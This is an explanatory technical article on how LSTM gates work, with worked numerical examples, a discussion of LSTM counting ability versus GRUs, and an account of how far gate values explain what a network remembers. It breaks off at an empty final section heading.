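# LSTM gates: what they compute and how far they explain what the network remembers

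## What an LSTM is and why it has gates

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for data that come in order, such as the words of a sentence or the daily rainfall over a river basin. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. At every step it computes multipliers called gates, which control how much of the old memory stays, how much new material enters and how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the first version, and flood forecasters still rely on its descendants in 2026. Each gate value lies between 0 and 1 and has a fixed role in the calculation, which makes the gates a tempting place to look for what a trained network remembers.

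### Recurrent networks and how they learn

An ordinary feedforward network turns one input into one output and keeps nothing afterwards. It can handle sequences if it receives the last few items together, but it can't use anything older than that window. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) gives the example of a model with a five-item window, which can never recover what came six steps ago.

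A recurrent network has feedback in place of the window. At step t it combines the current input with its own internal values from the step before:

```
h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t-1) + b)
```

Here x_t is the current item as a list of numbers (a vector), and h_t is the list of internal values (the hidden state). W_x and W_h are tables of weights (matrices), and b is a list of offsets (biases). The logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. Because h_t depends on h_(t-1), which depends on h_(t-2), and so on back to the beginning, any earlier item can in principle affect the current output.

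Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. The standard method, backpropagation, uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The feedback loop complicates this. Backpropagation through time handles the loop by first unfolding the network, treating each step as a separate layer, with all the layers sharing one set of weights. A sequence of 100 items becomes a network 100 layers deep. The method then works from the last layer to the first and adds up what every layer contributes to the change in each shared weight.

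The error signal is multiplied by another factor at each layer on the way back. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so with a connection weight of 1 the signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its size within ten steps. Large weights can instead make it explode. Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris (2019), in *Understanding LSTM*, put the practical reach of plain recurrent networks at about ten steps, against more than 1,000 for an LSTM. A plain network has room to store an early item, but it gets no usable training signal for learning to do so.

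### The equations

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, the cell state c and the hidden state h. One coordinate of the cell state, together with its own gate values, is a cell. The modern form, which Lipton and colleagues give with the letter s where c stands here, has six lines:

```
f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fh h_(t-1) + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_ih h_(t-1) + b_i)       input gate
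o_t = σ(W_ox x_t + W_oh h_(t-1) + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_gx x_t + W_gh h_(t-1) + b_g)    candidate
c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t              cell state
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)                        hidden state
```

The star means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so the third forget gate value multiplies only the third stored value. The function tanh maps any number to a value between -1 and 1. If the network has n cells, f, i, o, g, c and h are each a list of n numbers. Each of the four matrices that multiply x_t has n rows and one column per input number, and each of the four that multiply h_(t-1) has n rows and n columns. Both c and h usually start at zero.

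At each step, the network computes a candidate value g for every cell. The input gate scales the candidate, the forget gate scales the cell's previous state, and the sum of the two results is the new cell state. The output gate scales the cell's output. The name "forget gate" confuses most newcomers because a value of 1 keeps everything and a value of 0 erases it.

The weights stay fixed after training, but the gate values change at every step because x_t and h_(t-1) change. The same word can therefore produce different forget gate values in different sentences.

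Cells also interact only through h_(t-1), which feeds every gate and every candidate at step t. In the line for c_t, each cell's storage is separate, combining only its own past value and its own candidate. But because the gates that control this storage depend on the whole hidden state, someone who wants to know why one forget gate closed may have to look at all of it.

Lipton and colleagues explain the name "long short-term memory" by distinguishing two kinds of memory in a network. The weights, which change slowly during training, act as long-term memory. The activations passed from step to step are short-term memory, and the cell state is a longer-lasting form of it.

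### Why the input and output gates exist

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber began with a memory unit that had no gates. This linear unit fed its own value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so a stored number stayed the same from step to step and an error signal passed back through it unchanged. They called this loop the constant error carousel. It could store information, but there was no good way to get information in and out.

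Suppose the unit should switch on when a particular symbol arrives and hold that value to the end of the sequence. To store the symbol, the single weight on the connection from the signal's source must be well away from zero. Later, irrelevant activity arrives through the same connection, and protecting the stored value from it requires a weight near zero. Training therefore pushes the weight in opposite directions, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called the input weight conflict. Their input gate resolves it with a separate, context-dependent multiplier that can be near 1 when the symbol arrives and near 0 afterwards, while the weight stays the same.

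The output weight conflict is the same problem for an outgoing weight. The weight has to pass the stored value to another unit at the step where it is useful and keep it from disturbing that unit at all other steps. The output gate controls this timing instead. As Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note, both conflicts also occur with short delays. They get worse as the delay grows, because the stored value needs protection for longer and more outputs that are already correct need protection from it.

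The output gate had some experimental support as well as the argument for it. In one task, the network had to predict each next symbol in strings from the embedded Reber grammar, a small diagram of permitted symbol sequences. Most of these predictions depend on recent symbols and are easy to learn, but the second-to-last symbol depends on the second, a T or a P, which the network has to remember until then. Without output gates, learning to hold the T or P interfered with the easy predictions, and training was not fast. With output gates, the LSTM failed in only two of 150 trials. The delays can be as short as nine steps, so the result is evidence about interference more than about long memory.

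A harder test of memory used two sequences, each about 100 symbols long, that differed only in their first and last symbols. The first symbol determined the last. The LSTM had one memory cell with an input gate and no output gate. It solved the task in all 18 trials, after 5,040 training sequences on average, while a plain recurrent network trained by backpropagation through time never did. When Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the predictable middle with random symbols, the LSTM still always succeeded, after 5,680 sequences on average. It also succeeded in a version with delays of at least 1,000 steps.

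Researchers have concluded that some tasks need only one kind of gate. A standard LSTM has all the gates regardless, so when someone interprets a network trained on such a task, an output gate whose values change may have very little effect.

### Why the forget gate came later

The 1997 design had no forget gate. Its cell state followed c_t = c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t, which is the modern equation with f fixed at 1. The network could clear such a cell only by adding a value that cancelled its contents. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber recognised that when a cell's inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative, its state drifts away from zero, the squashing function flattens out and the gradient vanishes after all. To counter this, they biased the input gates towards zero at the start of training. They also reset the network's activations after every sequence, which limited the time the drift had to build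 up.

Many real input streams have no marked endings at which to reset the cell state. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins pointed out in *Learning to Forget* (2000) that on such a stream the state can grow without limit until the network breaks down. For example, a cell that adds 0.1 at every step holds 100 after 1,000 steps. Since tanh(100) is effectively 1, adding or subtracting another 0.1 then has practically no effect on the cell's output.

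Gers and his co-authors converted benchmark problems on which the standard LSTM had beaten other recurrent networks into continuous streams. Every method failed on these versions, including the standard LSTM. Adding a forget gate, a multiplier that lets the network learn when to clear a cell, allowed the LSTM to solve them easily. This is good evidence for the gate because the two LSTMs differed only in that respect.

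The forget gate multiplies the stored value by a learned factor at every step, so a cell keeps its contents over a long span only if the gate stays very close to 1. Setting the gate's bias b_f to a positive number before training helps with this. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses an initial bias of 3 in its version of Google's flood-forecasting LSTM. When the other terms in the forget gate are near zero, the gate's value is σ(3), or about 0.95, so the untrained network keeps about 95% of each stored value from one step to the next.

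Peephole connections are a common variation on the LSTM design. They feed the cell state directly into the gates. Without them, the gates receive only the current input and the hidden state, so they get no information from a cell whose output gate is closed. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, found that an LSTM with peepholes could learn to distinguish spikes 50 steps apart from spikes 49 steps apart.

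The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, has no separate cell state. An update gate sets how much of the next hidden state comes from the old hidden state and how much from a new candidate, so keeping more of the old state means adding less of the candidate. A reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into computing the candidate.

### Where LSTMs run in 2026

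River forecasting is probably the clearest case of an LSTM in daily public use. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes the LSTM-based model that currently produces the river forecasts on Flood Hub, Google's flood-warning service. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) reports that these forecasts cover more than two billion people in 150 countries, and announces a second LSTM that warns of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead.

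The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' global streamflow model, described in *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026), is a standard single-layer LSTM with 1,024 cells. It reads 180 days of weather for one river basin and produces ten days of streamflow values. A single run on one river involves 552,960 gate values. Each is easy to read, but there are too many for anyone to read them all.

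The transformer has replaced the LSTM in language modelling. It looks back at all earlier items directly instead of depending on a state carried from step to step, but its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Gates have returned as part of the effort to reduce that computation. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) list recent language models, among them Nemotron Nano, Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid, that replace many of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. The designs they compare for this role, including their own LSTM descendant xLSTM, all carry a gated state forward.

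Elsewhere, the choice between an LSTM and a transformer depends on the data. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) still calls the LSTM a strong baseline when histories are of moderate length and data are limited, but recommends starting with a transformer when the context is long.

### Two questions inside the word "interpretable"

People who call an LSTM interpretable because it has gates may mean that a number inside the network has a readable meaning, or that reading the number explains or predicts what the network does. These claims need different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

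Part of what a gate value means follows directly from the equations. A forget gate of 0.98 means that the cell keeps 98 per cent of its stored value at that step. This is true of every LSTM, including an untrained one with random weights, so it cannot by itself be a discovery about a trained network. The equations do not specify what the stored value represents. To show that a cell tracks, say, whether the current text is inside quotation marks, someone has to compare the cell's values with the quotation marks in a large amount of text.

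Even if the comparison comes out well, the output may not depend on that cell. Its output gate may be closed at the steps that matter, or later layers may give it almost no weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described two versions of this in 1997, as a training difficulty they called the "abuse problem". Early in training, a network tends to use some memory cells as constant offsets for other units. Such a cell holds a steady value throughout the sequence and would look like perfect memory on a plot, but it records nothing about the input. They also described pairs of cells that store the same information. Both cells have a readable meaning, but removing one might change nothing in the output.

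Conversely, a statistical model fitted to all the gate values at once might predict the network's next output very well even if no single gate corresponds to anything a person could name. Such a model would be of little help to someone who wants to know what the network remembers.

Comparing a cell's values with a known property of the input can establish what the cell tracks. The direct way to test whether the network uses that information is to change the stored value, run the network again and see whether the output changes.

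## Working out one cell's state by hand

Interpreting the effect of changing a stored value requires knowing how that value was computed. The arithmetic for one cell at one time step is short enough to do on paper.

### One step with numbers

Suppose a cell holds 2.0 from the previous step, and its gates and candidate at the current step are f = 0.9, i = 0.5, g = -0.4 and o = 0.8.

```
kept:       f * c_old   = 0.9 * 2.0        =  1.8
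written:    i * g       = 0.5 * (-0.4)     = -0.2
new state:  c           = 1.8 - 0.2        =  1.6
revealed:   h           = 0.8 * tanh(1.6)  =  0.8 * 0.92 = 0.74
```

The cell state fell from 2.0 to 1.6. The forget gate multiplied the old value by 0.9, which removed 0.2. The input gate multiplied the candidate value of −0.4 by 0.5, and adding the result lowered the state by another 0.2. The tanh function then reduced 1.6 to 0.92, and the output gate multiplied that by 0.8 to give a hidden state of about 0.74.

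Different gate values can produce the same cell state. With the forget and input gates both at 1, the same candidate also gives 2.0 - 0.4 = 1.6. The hidden value doesn't identify the cell state either, since a state of 0.94 with the output gate at 1 also produces 0.74.

### The four extreme settings

Setting the forget and input gates to their limits, 0 or 1, gives four basic operations. The table shows the result of each for an old state of 2.0 and a candidate of -0.4.

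| Forget gate | Input gate | New cell state | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | keep |
| 0 | 1 | -0.4 | overwrite |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | accumulate |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | clear |

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so real gates only approximate these operations. σ(5) is 0.993, σ(10) is 0.99995, and σ(20) falls short of 1 by about two billionths.

Accumulating is the only one of the four that can move a cell's state outside the range from -1 to 1. An overwritten cell holds a candidate, which always lies in that range. An accumulating cell can move by up to 1 at every step for as long as the sequence lasts.

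The output gate and the tanh determine how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives. With o = 0, the hidden value is 0 whatever the cell holds, and the stored value is unchanged. With o = 1, the tanh still compresses the state, so 1, 2 and 3 become 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, and in 32-bit arithmetic 10 becomes exactly 1. Later layers can therefore easily distinguish a state of zero from other states, but they receive the same value for 50 and 51.

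### A switch for quotation marks

The first hand-built cell should hold 1 inside quotation marks and 0 outside them. Researchers have found cells that behave like this in trained language models. The text uses straight quotation marks, which look the same at both ends of a quotation, so the cell's response to a mark has to depend on what it already holds. Let x be 1 for a quotation mark and 0 for anything else.

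```
f_t = σ(20 - 40 x_t)
i_t = σ(-20 + 40 x_t - 60 h_(t-1))
o_t = σ(20)
g_t = tanh(20)
```

The candidate is always 1 and the output gate is always open. On the string `a"bc"d`, with values rounded, the cell runs as follows.

| Character | h before | f | i | c | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| b | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| c | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
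| " | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell keeps its state when it reads an ordinary letter. The first mark overwrites the state with 1. At the second mark, the hidden value of 0.76 lowers the input gate's sum to 20 - 45.7 = -25.7, so the gate stays shut and the state resets to 0.

The forget gate has the same value at both marks, so a plot of it would show where the marks are but not which text is inside them. The switch also works only if its output gate stays open. If that gate were closed just before the closing mark, the switch would write another 1 at that mark and stay on.

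In effect, the cell computes whether the number of marks so far is odd or even, a property called parity. If one mark is missing, the result stays wrong until the next stray mark corrects it.

### A counter

The second cell adds 1 for each "a" and subtracts 1 for each "b". Let a_t be 1 when the current character is "a", and b_t be 1 when it is "b".

```
f_t = σ(20)
i_t = σ(20)
o_t = σ(20)
g_t = tanh(20 a_t - 20 b_t)
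```

On `aaabbb` the cell state goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 and the hidden value goes 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.96, 0.76, 0. Any other character gives a candidate of tanh(0) = 0, so the count does not change.

All three gates stay at 1, so plotting them gives three flat lines. The counting shows up only in the candidate and the cell state.

A final 0 means that the string has equal numbers of a's and b's, in any order, so `abab` and `bbaa` also end at 0. To accept only strings of n a's followed by n b's, written a^n b^n, a network also needs a way to record that the b's have begun.

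The counter is also very sensitive to its forget gate. With f = 0.95 instead of 1, the states on `aaabbb` are 1, 1.95, 2.85, 1.71, 0.62 and -0.41, so the count passes zero before the string is over. After n a's and n b's, the final state is

```
-(1 - f^n)² / (1 - f)
```

which for f close to 1 is roughly -n²(1 - f). Doubling the length makes the error about four times as large. At n = 100, a forget gate of 0.999 leaves the count 9 below zero, and keeping the error under half a unit requires a gate above 0.99995. Subtracting a little less for each "b" can cancel the leak, but the right amount to subtract is f^n, which is different for every length. A network that has made this correction for the lengths in its training data will be wrong at others.

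In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a complete LSTM around such a counter. The network has three cells and predicts the next symbol of an a^n b^n string. The third cell is the counter above, with weights and biases of 127 where this one has 20. The other two are set to 1 by a start symbol and hold that value for the rest of the string.

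Only one output gate is open at a time: the first cell's at the start symbol, the second's at each "a", and the third's at each "b". The hidden state is therefore all zeros only when a "b" has just brought the count to zero, and the output layer then predicts that the string ends. The network gives the correct probabilities for any n, and Lan and colleagues checked every length up to 1,500.

Two of the network's three cells hold a constant, but the network needs them because their output gates carry the information about the current symbol. These cells would look useless on a plot of the cell state.

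### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU can't

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) studied what recurrent networks can compute under the realistic limits of finite precision and one step per input symbol. Older proofs that such networks can do anything a computer can assumed infinitely precise numbers and unlimited time.

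Weiss and colleagues compared the LSTM with a counter machine, which has a fixed set of control states and some counters. At each step the machine can raise a counter by one, lower it by one, leave it alone or reset it, and it can check whether a counter is at zero. In the LSTM, accumulating with a candidate of 1 or -1 raises or lowers the count, keeping leaves it alone, and clearing resets it. Because each of these settings puts the gates at their limits, Weiss and colleagues expected training to reach and hold them fairly easily.

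The GRU has no accumulate setting. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, where the update gate's value z is the weight on the old state. The old state and the candidate both lie between -1 and 1, so their average does too, and the state can't grow with the count.

A GRU could instead encode a count in ever smaller steps, for example by halving its state at each "a". But it would soon run out of numerical precision, and it has no matching operation for doubling the state at each "b". Halving also requires z to stay at exactly 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest and therefore most sensitive to small disturbances. An LSTM whose input gate is tied to its forget gate by i = 1 - f loses its counter for the same reason as the GRU.

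Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, made the comparison exact by letting all the weights grow without limit, so that every gate becomes 0 or 1. The update then multiplies the old value by 0 or 1 and adds -1, 0 or 1. The number of values a cell can take grows in proportion to input length, whereas a GRU treated the same way has a fixed number of states.

The correspondence with a counter machine isn't perfect. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) points out that this idealised LSTM can test whether a count is at most 5, for example, while the classical machine can only test for zero. In practice, the count also can't grow without bound. In 32-bit arithmetic it stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 no longer changes the stored number.

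Counting doesn't give the network a general memory. Weiss and colleagues proved that no counter machine can recognise palindromes, strings whose second half mirrors the first. A first half of 20 letters drawn from "a" and "b" has 1,048,576 possibilities, and the machine would have to distinguish all of them. After 20 letters, two counters that each move by at most 1 per step have only 41 × 41 = 1,681 possible combinations of values. Adding control states helps with short strings, but their number is fixed, and the number of possible first halves doubles with each extra letter.

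### Where trained counters fail

Weiss and colleagues then trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of ten units, to accept a^n b^n strings and reject others, using strings up to n = 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected a^n b^n and accepted strings with one "b" too many. The GRU made the latter mistake above n = 38, well within its training range.

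Trained on a^n b^n c^n up to n = 50, the LSTM was right up to n = 100. The GRU wrongly accepted a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's.

The LSTM misclassified a string of 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, but a plot of its ten cell states still showed a cell climbing through the a's and descending through the b's. For a^n b^n c^n, two cells did the counting, as in the textbook solution. The GRU's plots showed no clear counter.

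Weiss and colleagues traced the LSTM's errors to gates that were not fully saturated (not close enough to 0 or 1). In their illustration, a cell adds 0.99 for each "a" and subtracts 0.98 for each "b". After 100 of each, it still holds 1.0, about enough to cancel one extra "b".

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on balanced brackets, where the count has to go up and down many times. The training strings had up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, nine of ten three-cell networks made no mistakes and the tenth made one. The researchers also trained networks on strings that interleaved six kinds of bracket, each balanced separately. In one eight-cell network, six of the cells tracked the six bracket depths almost exactly.

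The same approach failed when two kinds of brackets had to nest properly, so that `([])` is valid and `([)]` is invalid. That task requires keeping track of the order of the open brackets as well as their number, and the best LSTM got only 1.46 per cent of the long strings right.

Suzgun and colleagues took the bracket results as evidence of unbounded counting. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the single-bracket task with ten one-cell LSTMs and extended the test to strings of 1,000 symbols. All ten made at least one error on every string of this length, with the first error at step 917 on average. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs went wrong shortly before the end because the count had reached zero too early. The leaky counter worked out above fails in the same direction.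 The researchers briefly inspected the networks and found few with any saturation.

Easy test strings can also make a network look better than it is. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Mean accuracy was 99.3 per cent when the wrong strings were random, but 74.4 per cent when they were near misses, such as strings with one "a" too few and one "b" too many. LSTMs with random, untrained gates and a trained output layer averaged 74.5 per cent on the near misses. Training the gates therefore did not improve mean accuracy on these strings, although the best fully trained network reached 87.5 per cent.

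Dave and colleagues partly blame the tanh, which brings successive counts so close together that the output layer can't separate them. The objection about easy test strings applies less to Weiss and colleagues' results. The blocks in their test strings were all within about two symbols of a common length, and the LSTM still scored 100 per cent on a^n b^n for n up to about 200.

### Counting in newer gated models

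Whether gates are tied or separate still matters in 2026. Hartl and colleagues trained small models on strings of length 128 and tested them on strings of length 2,048. On a^n b^n, their own xLSTM, which has separate gates, reached 89 per cent accuracy. Mamba-2, which uses a single learned quantity to set both gates, reached 24 per cent.

The Mamba-2 formulas imply that the forget gate f and the input gate i are related by f = e^(-a·i), where a is a learned constant that can't be negative. So unless a is close to zero, every write erases some of what the model has stored. With a = 0.05, writing at full strength (i = 1) lowers the forget gate to 0.95.

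Gate design doesn't fully explain these results. One version of Gated DeltaNet removes the old value stored under a key before writing a new one. It scored 98 per cent on a^n b^n, beating xLSTM, though Hartl and colleagues had expected overwriting to interfere with counting. But it scored only 23 per cent on a^n b^n c^n, against 93 for xLSTM. All these figures are the best of five training runs, so a typical run did worse.

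The xLSTM that counted well failed at parity, which is the quotation-mark problem, even at the training length. Its gates depend only on the current input, whereas the switch above needs an input gate that also receives the previous hidden value. When Hartl and colleagues added layers with that feedback, the model solved parity perfectly at every length.

Ordinary LSTMs also seem to maintain switches more reliably than counts. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) covers fifteen tasks on symbol strings. Of 19 LSTM runs that fitted their training lengths, 12 also worked on longer strings. All 12 were on tasks that need only a fixed number of states, a group that includes parity. A likely reason is that overwriting and clearing remove accumulated error. Each quotation mark sets the switch back to almost exactly 0 or 1, while a counter carries every small error forward.

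### What the gates permit and what training finds

An LSTM with suitable weights can count exactly, but training usually produces one that counts only approximately. Lan and colleagues tested whether better training would help. They trained LSTMs of the same size as their hand-built one in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the usual precautions against overfitting. The best network, trained on strings up to n = 21, was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one "b" too few. One of its cells was clearly counting, but imprecisely, and the researchers could not say what the other two contributed.

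The standard training error is almost the same for this network and the perfect one, at 0.358. Long strings are rare in the training data, so failing on them adds almost nothing to the error. Common penalties on large weights put the exact solution at a further disadvantage, because saturating a gate takes large weights. Under one such penalty, the hand-built network scored about 250 and the trained one about 17, where lower is better. Some of that gap comes from the choice of 127 for the weights, since weights of 20 would incur a much smaller penalty.

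Lan and colleagues got the opposite ranking by penalising the number of bits needed to write the weights down. A round 127 takes fewer bits than a finely adjusted decimal. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same contrast for a^n b^n, where a hand-built network's weights take 274 bits and a trained one's take 5,524, with nearly identical fit to the test strings.

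Such a score changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary search instead. They found small networks that they could prove correct for inputs of any length, though these were free-form networks, not LSTMs.

Ordinary training occasionally produces a lasting counter. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) found that LSTMs trained in the same way often differed in how far they could count, and that they sometimes used several cells together to do it. The most successful LSTM in *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) had peephole connections and was trained only on strings up to n = 10. It was still correct beyond n = 10,000, where testing stopped because longer strings took too much computation. Its state fell by about 0.4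 for each "a", so someone looking for a cell whose value rose by 1 would have missed the counter.

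## Measuring how long a cell keeps an input

The counter with a forget gate of 0.95 reached zero too early on `aaabbb` because the gate had shrunk the contributions of the three a's more often than those of the three b's. Unrolling the cell-state equation gives the exact share of each old candidate that is still in the cell.

### The cell state as a weighted sum

The equation c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t contains the previous state, which has the same formula one step earlier. Substituting that formula, and then the one before it, leads back to the start of the sequence. For a cell that starts at zero, three steps give

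```
c_3 = i_3 g_3  +  f_3 i_2 g_2  +  f_3 f_2 i_1 g_1
```

and in general

```
c_t = sum over j of  w_j * g_j
w_j = i_j * f_(j+1) * f_(j+2) * ... * f_t
```

The multiplier w_j is the retention weight of candidate j at step t. It equals the input gate at step j times the forget gates from step j+1 through step t. The product excludes the forget gate at step j because that gate acts on what the cell held before candidate j was added.

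In one example, a cell has input gate values of 1, 0.2 and 0 over three steps, candidate values of 0.8, -0.5 and 0.6, and forget gate values of 0.9 at the second step and 0.95 at the third.

| Step | Input gate | Later forget gates | Retention weight | Candidate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.8 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | -0.5 | -0.095 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

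The contributions add up to 0.589. Running the cell forward gives the same result, with states of 0.8, 0.62 and 0.589.

Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and can only stay the same or fall as the sequence goes on. A single forget gate near 0 erases almost everything written before it. Many gates slightly below 1 have a similar effect more slowly. After 100 steps at 0.99, only 37 per cent of a value remains. In the leaky counter, the first "a" ends with a weight of 0.77 and the last "b" with a weight of 1, which accounts for the final count of -0.41.

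A candidate's weight also differs from its contribution to the state. The third candidate above was fairly large, but the input gate blocked it, so its weight was low. A candidate of nearly zero can have a high weight if the cell admits and keeps it, but it has almost no effect on the state.

### Testing how much the sum does

The expansion holds for every LSTM, trained or not, so it can't show that LSTMs work because of the sum. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, tested this by removing parts of the network and training what was left. They treated the LSTM as two combined recurrent systems. The first is the candidate line, a plain recurrent network that takes the previous hidden state as input. The second is the cell state, which adds up that network's outputs with weights set by the gates.

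They built four reduced models:

- **No gates.** Only the plain recurrent network remains.
- **No recurrent candidate.** The candidate becomes a linear function of the current input, with no hidden state and no tanh. The gates still read the hidden state.
- **No recurrent candidate or output gate.** The hidden state is simply tanh(c).
- **No recurrent candidate, and no hidden state in the gates.** The gates and the candidate see only the current input, so the cell state is the only thing that passes from one step to the next.

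The tasks were language modelling on the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of English news text), question answering with two existing systems, BiDAF and DrQA, parsing English sentences, and translating English into German. Perplexity, the measure for language modelling, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Higher is better for the other measures.

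| Task and measure | Full LSTM | No recurrent candidate | Also no output gate | Also no hidden state in gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, medium (perplexity) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Penn Treebank, large (perplexity) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| BiDAF (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| DrQA (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing (labelled attachment) | 88.05 | 88.49 | 88.31 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
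| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 38.36 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

The column without hidden state in the gates removes the recurrent candidate but keeps an output gate.

Removing the recurrent candidate improved language modelling and made little difference on the other tasks, where the largest loss was one F1 point on DrQA. Levy and colleagues used settings that other researchers had tuned for full LSTMs, which put the reduced models at a disadvantage, so scores this close are good evidence that these tasks don't need a recurrent candidate. They ran the full LSTM five times to measure chance variation but reported only one score for each reduced model, so small differences between the reduced models may be due to chance.

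The poor scores without gates are harder to interpret. A plain recurrent network is difficult to train, and in the translation experiment its gradients exploded until the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth. A perplexity of 140.9 may therefore reflect failed training as much as limits on what the network can compute. The question-answering scores have a different weakness, because BiDAF's attention mechanism can also carry context. Language modelling is probably the fairest test. In that test, with the recurrent candidate already removed, also removing the hidden state from the gates raised perplexity from 80.5 to 83.3 for the medium model and from 76.0 to 82.9 for the large one.

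### How the sum compares with attention

Attention, the operation a transformer uses to retrieve information from earlier items, also computes a weighted sum. It scores each earlier item against the current one and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Levy and colleagues call the LSTM's memory a "cousin" of attention but point out several differences.

An attention head gives each earlier item one weight, while an LSTM gives it a separate weight in every cell. The LSTM's weights within a cell also don't have to add up to 1. In the exact counter they are all 1, so after 500 symbols they total 500. Tying the gates by i = 1 - f limits the total to 1 and turns the sum into an average, so such a cell can't count.

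The most important difference for memory is that attention computes its weights afresh at every step, so an item that has had no weight for 100 steps can receive a high one at the next. An LSTM's retention weight can't recover once it has fallen to zero. But the LSTM never has to reread the sequence, so its computation grows only linearly with the sequence's length.

Some recent transformers use both kinds of weight. In *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), each attention head computes a forget gate from the current input. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) writes out the resulting sum, which multiplies each item's attention term by the product of all later forget gates, the same product as in the retention weight. A close match between an earlier item and the current one can still partly make up for the decay, because the attention term depends on both.

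Levy and colleagues plotted the weights of their model with no recurrent candidate and no output gate, much as other researchers plot attention. In the language model, common function words lost their weight quickly, while rarer words that signalled the topic kept theirs over very long distances. The parser kept function words that help determine syntax, and tended to keep the head word of a phrase until the phrase ended. Each square in these plots combines the weights of all cells into one number, the length of the weight vector, so a word that a few cells kept perfectly could look the same as one that many cells kept weakly. The plots also leave out the size of the candidates, which has no upper limit in this model.

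### Why a weight on a candidate is not a weight on an input

In a full LSTM, the retention weights describe the cell state exactly but are a poor guide to which inputs produced it, partly because the inputs also set the gates. Suppose that in the three-step example the second item set the forget gate to 0.9, and a different item would have set it to 0.1. The first candidate would then contribute 0.076 instead of 0.684. Swapping the second item would change the state by about 0.61, although that item's own contribution was only -0.095.

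The quotation-mark switch is a more extreme case. At the closing mark, its forget and input gates are both 0, so every retention weight is 0. The state of 0 is correct and depends on both marks, even though both have a weight of 0.

The weight for a step can also understate how long the network remembers what it read there, because each candidate depends on the previous hidden state. The candidate at step 50 may repeat something the network read at step 3. The weight for step 3 could have reached zero long before, but the information is now stored under step 50. A cell that holds information only briefly can therefore take part in a long memory if other cells keep rewriting what it loses.

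Levy and colleagues' second model removes this problem with the candidates, but its gates still depend on the hidden state and therefore on all earlier inputs. The weights give a fuller account of newer models such as Mamba and Griffin, whose gates do not depend on a hidden state. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) unrolls these models into attention-like tables.

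### From a forget gate to a timescale

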